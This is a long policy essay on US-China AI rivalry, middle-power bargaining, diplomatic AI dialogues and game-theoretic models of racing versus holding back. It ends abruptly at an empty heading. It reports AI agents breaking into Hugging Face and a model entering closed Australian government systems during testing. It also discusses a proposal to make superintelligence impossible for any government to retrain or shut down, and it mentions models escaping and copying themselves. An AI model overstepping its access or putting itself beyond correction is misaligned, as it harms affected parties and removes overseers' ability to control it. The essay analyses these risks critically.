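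The evidence is more mixed now. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that US private investment in AI was more than 23 times China's in 2025, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. A country determined to win at any cost would presumably spend more. But Chinese models close to the frontier are available very cheaply, so China may be able to keep up without matching American budgets.

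The United States looks more like a country in a race than it did in 2025. Its president talks about AI as something one side wins, and in June 2026 his government briefly restricted foreigners' access to an American company's best models. A Chinese analyst would find plenty of evidence that the United States will race whatever China does. This supports the warning in *Against racing to AGI* that racing can bring about the threat it is meant to answer.

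The paper's alternative is cooperation, with inspections and penalties so that neither side has to trust the other. By its own account, there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to outweigh the benefit of a decisive advantage. So the claim that nobody can make a rival stop remains the best argument for primacy. An American president might accept every other objection to primacy and still refuse to halt until someone had shown how to enforce a halt on China.

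### Talks that are not negotiations

The United States and China could work together on some dangers while they compete. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, want government experts from both countries to meet regularly and share what they know about making AI safe. They do not want an arms control agreement, a binding treaty or even shared norms.

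The experts would start with a few dangers that both governments recognise, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI whose mistakes could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models before release and what it does about the problems it finds. They could also compare ways to make models do what their users intend and to keep models inside secure test environments. Either side could contact the other if something urgent happened between meetings.

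MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt safety measures whether or not the other did. The model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this was sensible and would have done it anyway, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

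They expect a more ambitious agenda to fail because it would turn safety into something to trade. A government about to introduce a useful test might wait to see what it could get in return. The talks would also cover subjects on which the two sides deeply distrust each other. Nearly all Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and China hopes to spread its technology around the world this way. If American officials asked for restrictions on open models in the name of safety, China would suspect them of trying to hold back its companies.

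American politicians would be just as suspicious of a request from China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software, and it gave selected organisations early access so they could protect themselves. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese banks and power companies might well be safer with such a tool, but the analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea of giving them access "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore leave out access to American models, along with export controls on chips.

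Even a modest meeting can go wrong, as happened at the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent mostly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to send both experts and officials senior enough to act on what they hear. They would consider red lines or limits on releasing models only after years of contact had built some trust.

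The plan is realistic. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describe a dialogue and an incident channel of similar scope. But parallel action works only for measures that each country would be willing to take alone. China loses little by keeping AI away from its nuclear launch orders, even if the United States does not do the same. Supporters of primacy believe that a country that gave up superintelligence alone could lose its independence, so each government would first want a firm promise from the other, which talks of this kind cannot produce.

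They might still change what governments want. If American and Chinese experts ran similar tests and both found that advanced models resisted control, each government would hear it from its own experts and know that the other had too. That would be a better basis for a coalition than a warning from a foreign campaign group. But building trust would take time, and MacCarthy and Schonander offer no way to slow AI development in the meantime.

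### Using leverage while it lasts

Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which would probably leave the United States far richer and stronger than its allies. It imagines the country producing 99 per cent of the world's output. Its advice is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of the European Union. It thinks their best asset is that the United States needs their help to beat China.

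The plan has two stages. During the period of very rapid AI progress, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they could. They would then use that strength to make sure that superintelligence, once built, refused to help the United States or China crush them. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough.

At the first stage, middle powers would demand the right to buy the best AI on the same terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed supply, buy large stakes in AI companies and support American foreign policy. AI companies would have reason to help, since foreign customers bring in money and foreign data centres make them less dependent on their own government.

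Access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit will go to whoever provides these other inputs. This argument is sensible if AI is a tool for existing businesses. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that could design and run new factories in America, and Forethought itself expects a burst of industrial growth to follow.

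The United States might refuse to sell, so middle powers would need another option. Forethought thinks China is the only one and says these countries should be ready to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead. It admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

Taiwan could hardly make such a threat, because it depends on American protection against China. Other countries face a different obstacle. Brookings points out that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply things the American AI industry needs, but Brookings thinks that using those supplies as a weapon would invite the confrontation a sensible plan should avoid. A threat to side with China might get a country better terms, or it might convince Washington to replace that country's suppliers as fast as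 possible.

Forethought's boldest idea for this stage is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if the United States built superintelligence and then cut them off. Without this kill switch, allies would have little reason to trust a promise of continued access, since America might no longer need them once it had superintelligence. But the United States would have to agree to the switch while it still needed its allies, knowing that it was giving up the freedom to change its mind.

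### An AI that refuses orders

Forethought argues that if middle powers saw the United States heading for total dominance, they should first demand a pause or slowdown. It thinks the United States might refuse, because it would lose a great deal by pausing if the risk of misaligned AI is low. It also thinks any pause would be temporary, since someone will eventually build superintelligence. It therefore says middle powers should also demand that the AI never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This demand would still let the United States become as rich as it liked.

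Forethought makes a good case that America would lose little from this. Conquering Britain or Japan is not an important American goal, and by giving up the option, the United States would gain trade, cooperation and allies who did not threaten its data centres. The earlier proposal to write respect for sovereignty into American AI relies on the same reasoning.

Making the promise last is much harder. A later president could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction or send soldiers to destroy the computers it runs on. The AI could bind the United States permanently only if it could defeat all of these attempts. Forethought admits that this would require "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". It also admits that inspectors could not tell whether the promise was binding from how developers had trained the AI, and would have to judge who would win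 a civil war between the AI and the American government. Forethought thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back.

Middle powers would also have to ask early, because their leverage shrinks as America pulls ahead. Forethought wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as a right to see the rules that govern the AI used by the US government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. These would be useful even if nobody attempted the rest of the plan.

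### Paying for a choice

*Middle power AI agency*, a Brookings paper, proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea invest together so that neither the United States nor China can dictate to them by cutting off their AI. They would still buy American and Chinese technology where it suited them, but would have alternatives for the most important uses. The paper suggests concentrating on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other places where customers care who controls the system. Competing with China on the price of ordinary factory robots would be hopeless, since China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

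The sums involved show how far behind these countries are:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private AI investment in the United States, 2025 | About $286 billion |
| Private AI investment in China, 2025 | $12.4 billion, without much of the state's money |
| Capital spending by five American technology companies, 2026 forecast | More than $700 billion |
| Cost of a credible middle-power effort, over several years | Several hundred billion dollars |
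| Money that European and national schemes could plausibly provide | Tens of billions of dollars |
| EU plan for up to seven large AI computing centres | Up to €10 billion of public money, and at least €20 billion of private money |
| Purchases by public authorities in the EU, each year | About €2 trillion |

The plan therefore needs roughly ten times as much money as governments seem ready to provide. Brookings suggests joint European borrowing, but the legal and political obstacles are serious, and some changes would need the consent of every EU member.

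Public purchasing is the more promising source. If EU authorities committed one per cent of their annual purchasing to AI from members of the group, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the computing centres. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did with its first customers. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, but Brookings hopes that national security exceptions will cover much of this.

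More money would not make these countries independent. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interfere with its supply. Washington may also object to allies building their own AI. The State Department drafted a letter telling governments that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that cooperate on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The letter seems to have been aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it, but its wording could also cover a group led by Japan and Europe. If the United States might punish allies for building their own AI, it would surely react more strongly to a coalition that tried to stop American AI development.

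### What bargaining assumes about loss of control

Both plans for middle powers assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Brookings never discusses the possibility of losing control. It raises concerns about who owns the AI in a power grid, but not about whether the owner could switch it off. Some of its proposals would still help a little, because a hospital that can easily change suppliers can also get rid of a system that behaves badly. Being able to change suppliers would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped from an American data centre.

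Forethought lists a race to build misaligned AI among the risks of a world with many strong powers, and hopes that middle powers might press the United States and China to slow down. But the second stage of its proposal depends on developers being able to give a superintelligence a lasting commitment to respect other countries. Developers who could do that would have solved much of the alignment problem. Otherwise, the AI might ignore the commitment along with everything else they had tried to teach it.

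The second stage could make a mistake permanent. An AI that no American government could retrain or shut down would respect Britain's sovereignty if its makers had got its goals right, but nobody could correct it if they had got them slightly wrong. The plan would protect middle powers from the United States by deliberately removing the human control that MIRI and others are trying to preserve. The kill switch fits better with their concerns, since allies might also use it against an AI that had turned on its builders, if they acted before it had copied itself elsewhere.

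Bargaining may improve a country's position if the builders keep control, but like the Vassal's Wager, it does nothing to make that more likely.

A country could still invest in its own AI and join a coalition later. The middle-power coalition would restrict its members' use of American and Chinese AI, which voters would accept more easily if they had an alternative. But the EU does not expect its first large computing centres to operate until around mid-2028, and Noetra's most ambitious model is due around 2030. The coalition's supporters want governments to act before AI automates most AI research, which may happen sooner.

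## Do governments see a shared threat?

Every plan for a coalition depends on governments seeing superintelligence as a danger to themselves, whoever builds it. In 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries publicly called for people to stay in control of AI. Governments give up very little by making such statements, so a better test is what each one promised to do, and whether that would require it to give up anything it wanted to keep.

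The kind of danger a government fears also matters, because a government worried about terrorists or a rival's lead has little reason to stop its own projects.

### What raised the alarm

The first shock of the year came in April, when Anthropic decided to withhold its model Mythos Preview from the public. The concern was mainly misuse, because anyone with the model could have attacked the software weaknesses it had found.

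Over the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In June another OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were closed to the public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

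The Australian case seems to have done little harm, but the model got into another country's government computers while its own developer was testing it before release. No criminal or foreign spy was using it. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating the AI products sold to Australians. The incident was far less serious than a system nobody can shut down, but it is a small example of the problem that worries coalition supporters, in which one country's developer makes a mistake and another country bears the consequences.

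In September, warnings came from people within the AI companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one researcher resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks, and that a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also slowed OpenAI's development, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

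The companies were offering to give something up, which makes their warnings more credible than an ordinary statement of concern. But outsiders can't easily check how much they slowed down, and if all the leading companies slow together, none loses ground to the others. When Amodei announced the slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Chinese state media called the slowdown a strategy of containment, so at least some of the foreign audience saw the warning as a hostile move.

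On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force in response to threats to peace, and the United States and China are both permanent members with a veto. In the terms of securitisation theory, the executives were presenting AI as a security threat, and their audience had the most legal power to act on it. But the briefing did not oblige anyone to act, and Trump had rejected international control of AI the day before.

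### What the middle powers signed

Middle powers have gone furthest in public. On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI systems. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of names published with the Call. Press reports give different totals because other leaders joined later.

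A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November. Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups signed a longer declaration there, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Call for Control, September | Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| States at launch | 20, plus the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
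| Dangers | AI that gets round safeguards and breaks into real systems; development too fast to manage | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; growing autonomy, misaligned models and loss of control |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | A common framework, with non-sensitive results published |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Urgent progress on reporting them |
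| Standards | Common standards across governments | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |

Neither group asks anyone to stop building more powerful AI. The Paris signatories name loss of control as a danger and connect it with misaligned models, so they accept that an AI system might be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. But they list it beside more familiar dangers, begin by calling AI an unprecedented driver of progress, and say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Testing and standards make sense for a technology that a government intends to adopt, but they would be an odd response to one it expected to kill its citizens.

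The closest thing to a coalition is the last request in the Call, which asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". MIRI's draft agreement also has thresholds and an international body, but it would make it illegal for a developer to cross the limit, whereas the Call would have states meet.

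Any later halt would need people who can measure what AI systems can do and a place where governments can respond quickly. An institution of this kind might still provide both, but the leaders only asked states to explore the idea. They set no threshold or date.

The Call also relies on testing before release, which would come too late for an incident like the one in June, when the developer's own test of the model was the problem. The Paris signatories partly fix this by applying safety standards throughout a model's life, including training and internal use. How much this protects depends on what each country's authorities require. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but they are American companies, and the US president opposes strong regulation.

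Many signatories seem to want more access to AI as well as more control over it. In the Call they ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That wording probably made it easier for countries as different as Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore to sign. The United Arab Emirates could sign without endangering its deal with Washington for chips and models. A coalition that cut its members off from American AI would have to ask some of these governments to give up access they want.

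### Who is missing

Neither the United States nor China signed either text at launch. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were also missing from the first list for the Call. France signed in Paris, but most of the governments that supported the Call in September were not on the first Paris list. Some may not have attended, so the drop from 20 states to six is only weak evidence that governments disliked the more detailed Paris text.

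Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are the three middle powers with the most leverage over the chip supply. Only the Netherlands signed either text at launch, and it signed both. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use ASML's machines as leverage, but the Dutch prime minister's support for independent testing is not a promise to stop selling those machines to anyone.

The September group would also have fallen short of the middle-power treaty's thresholds of 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population. On 2025 figures, its 20 countries have roughly 15 per cent of the output and 6 per cent of the population. Counting the whole European Union, because the Commission's president signed, raises the output to about a quarter but the population to only about 9 per cent. Even this support was for a text with no sanctions, trade restrictions or limits on research.

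Some companies were missing too. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral joined OpenAI and Anthropic in Paris, but the first list did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. A common testing framework could still work without them at first, while a slowdown would be much harder because each company that stayed out would give the others a reason to hurry.

The governments in these groups are mostly supporting rules that would burden companies in other countries. Mandatory testing would delay products and cost money, and the companies with the most advanced models are largely American and Chinese. A country with no such company can easily support the rule, and has good reason to, since it would share the danger but not most of the profit. It is therefore hard to tell from these signatures how a government would behave if its own industry had to stop.

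### The Beijing summit

The US and Chinese governments have the most to give up. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this a few days later. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the two countries needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but he mentioned no particular danger.

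Bessent named one shared threat, the spread of powerful models to non-state groups, and expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, the talks would end a two-year freeze in direct official contact on AI safety. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on guardrails in Beijing.

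The talks began later than Bessent had hoped. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September, about four months after the summit. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

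On the American side, the Treasury handled AI along with tariffs and farm exports. The reason may have been practical, since Treasury Secretary Bessent already had a working relationship with Chinese negotiators. But governments don't usually put the finance ministry in charge of dealing with a threat to their survival.

### Two versions of the September agreement

After Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments each published an account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

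| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

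According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The American term covers all AI, which makes it harder to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense. For example, a rule against developing "super intelligence" would seem to ban the whole AI industry.

The texts agree on the more important points. Both governments want to exchange views and mention benefits alongside risks, but neither specifies a risk or promises to limit anything. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's favourable comments on the new dialogue, but a government can welcome such talks without fearing superintelligence.

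The incident channel is the most concrete result. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese power company's network, for example, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. CBS News reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

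Neither government has made public who would answer that call, which incidents would require one, or what should happen next. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria a technical event could still look like an attack. If a model similar to the one in the June incident in Australia had entered a Chinese government database without reaching any personal records, it is unclear whether the United States would have had to report it. A low reporting threshold would produce many reports of minor incidents, while a high one might exclude the early signs of a serious failure.

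Using the channel would also require a government to admit to its main rival that one of its companies had lost control of a model. The report might reveal a weakness in the government's defences or show the rival what the model could do. Officials will be tempted to wait until they know more, which could take longer than the incident. A government's first embarrassing report will be better evidence that governments see a shared threat than the agreement to set up the channel.

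### Whether the dialogue met

The next session was due in November. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would take part. Spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Bessent gave the clearest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. China's published summary did not list the subjects he described.

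The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, Gilad Abiri still described the session as planned for that month. If it took place in the last days of November, neither government seems to have announced it or published a result.

The public evidence is limited to one exchange during trade talks in September and a good deal of discussion about the next exchange. A private meeting may have happened, and early talks between rivals often achieve more without publicity.

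### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to control and suppress the technology. Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

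This was still a change for Trump, who in September had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was. Two months later he accepted that some guardrails were desirable, but nobody defined them, so he may have accepted very little.

The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also address one way people might lose control of AI, which is by handing it one military decision after another.

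The promise is loosely worded, at least in Bessent's account. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations, and the word "involved" would cover an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour. Neither side has described a way to check compliance. Most armed forces presumably want a person to approve major operations anyway, so the agreement requires little that the two governments would not do on their own.

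In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent thought competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions. He may be right, because the agreement, unlike a halt, doesn't require either country to build weaker AI.

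China also objected to a different sort of coalition, an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (Zeng, 2026) reported that when a reporter asked Mao Ning on 16 November whether the agreement would affect the summit, she answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. China would be just as suspicious of a broader AI coalition led by Washington unless it had helped design it.

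### How Chinese experts describe the danger

Chinese officials have said little publicly about what loss of control would involve. Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" could apply to a superintelligence, an autonomous weapon or a badly designed chatbot. Experts at Chinese universities and research institutes have been more precise, and aisafetychina collected several of their views around the May summit.

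The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, came closest to the argument for a coalition. It warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial, social and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and influence to lead the world towards effective governance. MIRI wants to begin with the same two countries for much the same reason. But CICIR wanted them to manage AI together as it advanced, and also valued the new opportunities it offered for development.

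Other experts preferred narrower cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises to rehearse each side's response to an AI crisis, and ways to report incidents. One of her main worries was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A separate text from the university's security studies centre, CISS, makes the same point about cyber incidents and adds that AI might let small groups or individuals do biological harm that once required a state laboratory.

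Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the dangers that cross borders. He wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the existing agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, and to negotiate red lines that both major powers could accept. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. If two governments with an obvious interest in avoiding accidental nuclear war can't keep AI out of nuclear command, they will find it much harder to ban the most profitable kinds of AI research.

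Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed loss of control over autonomous systems as a subject for cooperation, but she objected to treating AI in general as a security problem. She worried that governments would use safety to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. She wrote that China would not accept a place in a system of risk assessment "defined unilaterally by the US". American chip controls make her concern understandable. Because of this concern, calling superintelligence a security threat could make Chinese experts less willing to cooperate, even if it helps persuade officials in Washington.

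After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, was more specific about what the next talks might cover. It cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who hoped to make progress on concrete problems in November. The governments could first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report one. The commentary mentions models that escape from their developers as an example.

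This suggests that loss of control, previously a subject of academic essays, had become a possible topic for official talks. That is well short of a plan to prevent superintelligence. But a definition of serious loss of control would help almost everyone who wants a stronger agreement later, because governments could hardly set a red line without one.

These sources probably make China look more worried than it is. The university experts were not speaking for the government, and a newsletter about AI safety selects for people who write about it. China is also behind in AI, so its appeals for restraint may serve its interests as well as express real concern. Still, the sources are evidence that some people in Beijing would already understand the problem if the United States made a proposal on loss of control.

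### What governments have been willing to pay for

Sarah Kreps told ABC News after the September summit that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because they had also "professed the value of AI for global competition". Their spending and restrictions support her view. Governments have already made sacrifices in the name of AI security, mostly to protect themselves from one another.

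The United States has limited what Nvidia, one of its most valuable companies, can sell to China, and in June it briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks its chip industry is many years behind. If he is right, Chinese companies are accepting weaker hardware so that China can eventually supply itself. Both governments therefore treat AI as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, but the threat each sees is the other country's power.

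Governments have agreed only to much less demanding measures on loss of control. They have promised to talk and to warn each other, and they may compare how they test models. In October the Trump administration also began setting up a system for policing developers, which could become more demanding if officials used it to delay a dangerous model. Britain has rejected a domestic ban on superintelligence.

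The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's gradual route to a halt, but it covers incidents that have already happened, whereas MIRI wants warnings of major training runs before they begin. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should therefore be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such a shared rule would be the first to place a serious burden on both countries' companies, and he sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle to it.

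Kyle Chan of Brookings expects cooperation to start smaller, with the exchange of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that even this could fail because the governments distrust each other. He is probably right about where it will start. Shared tests might gradually persuade both governments that the danger is real, but so far neither has agreed to forgo a more powerful system that its own developers could build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

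## When would rivals hold back?

Two governments can both fear superintelligence and still fail to stop building it, because neither knows what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes this problem in two simple ways. In one, a state gains by racing no matter what its rival does, while in the other, it gains by holding back as long as its rival does too. A coalition is much more likely to succeed if the second description is accurate.

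A state that gains by racing, whatever its rival does, is in a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the idea to RAND's work in the 1950s. Police question two partners in crime separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the partner does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a military version in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over autonomous weapons. If both countries accept limits, they stay roughly equal. If only the rival does, the minister's country gains a decisive edge in the air. If neither does, both end up in an expensive and dangerous arms race. A signed promise changes little, because each side still gains by breaking it.

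In an assurance game, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will turn up goes after a rabbit. Both outcomes are stable, and the hunters miss the better one only if they doubt each other.

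Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how changing a few judgements turns one game into the other. Only the order of their payoffs matters, not their size.

| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

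Lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 does not end the prisoner's dilemma, since each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The game changes only when holding back together becomes better than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach that result by doubting that a lone racer would gain a decisive advantage and by adding the benefits of cooperation. They could also have included the risk that a state racing alone loses control of what it builds.

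*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so they can show restraint only by building it more carefully, not by halting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

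### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence creates an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma." Katzke and Futerman agree with supporters of racing that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. They also assume that states understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating in three ways.

The first danger, which MAIM relies on, is that a rival attacks the project before it is finished. A state could avoid this only if its rival was unaware of the danger the project posed, could not see the project, or expected to win the race. But an unaware rival would not be racing, so the state would not need to race either. Hiding a project of this size would be very hard. And a rival that expects to win must be close behind, so the state would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to leave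 time for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave researchers the least time to develop new ways to control a system that could defeat every army, including its owner's.

A third danger is that success would give the few people in charge of the system the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. An American project started to defend democracy could give a company or a small group of officials the power to overthrow it.

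The argument works well against someone whose reason for racing is that the advantage would be decisive. It has much less force against someone who expects a smaller advantage, but that person also has less reason to hurry. Still, the argument doesn't prove that states will hold back, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

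Katzke and Futerman think a modest amount of trust would usually be enough. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections can be far from perfect and that little enforcement may be needed. Both conclusions depend on their assumption that states gain far more by holding back together than by racing.

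### What inspections cost in secrecy

States agree to end arms races less often than one would expect, given how wasteful the races are. Katzke and Futerman, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attribute this to the problem of monitoring. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not enough to endanger it. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns what weapons it does have.

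Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that make this problem worse. If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close look exposes more secrets. AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty that tried to control all of it would fail.

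They are more hopeful that rivals would hold back on superintelligence alone. A project to build it would need unusually large data centres, which rivals can already see from outside, and no economy would yet depend on the result. A state could protect other secrets by keeping its largest training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI.

This fits a separate government project better than the companies now at the frontier. A company might sell a model to the public and use the same model in the same building to speed up its own research. Inspectors would have to examine the company's methods as well as its chips to tell whether that research was heading toward superintelligence, and those methods are what competitors most want to steal.

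### A worked example

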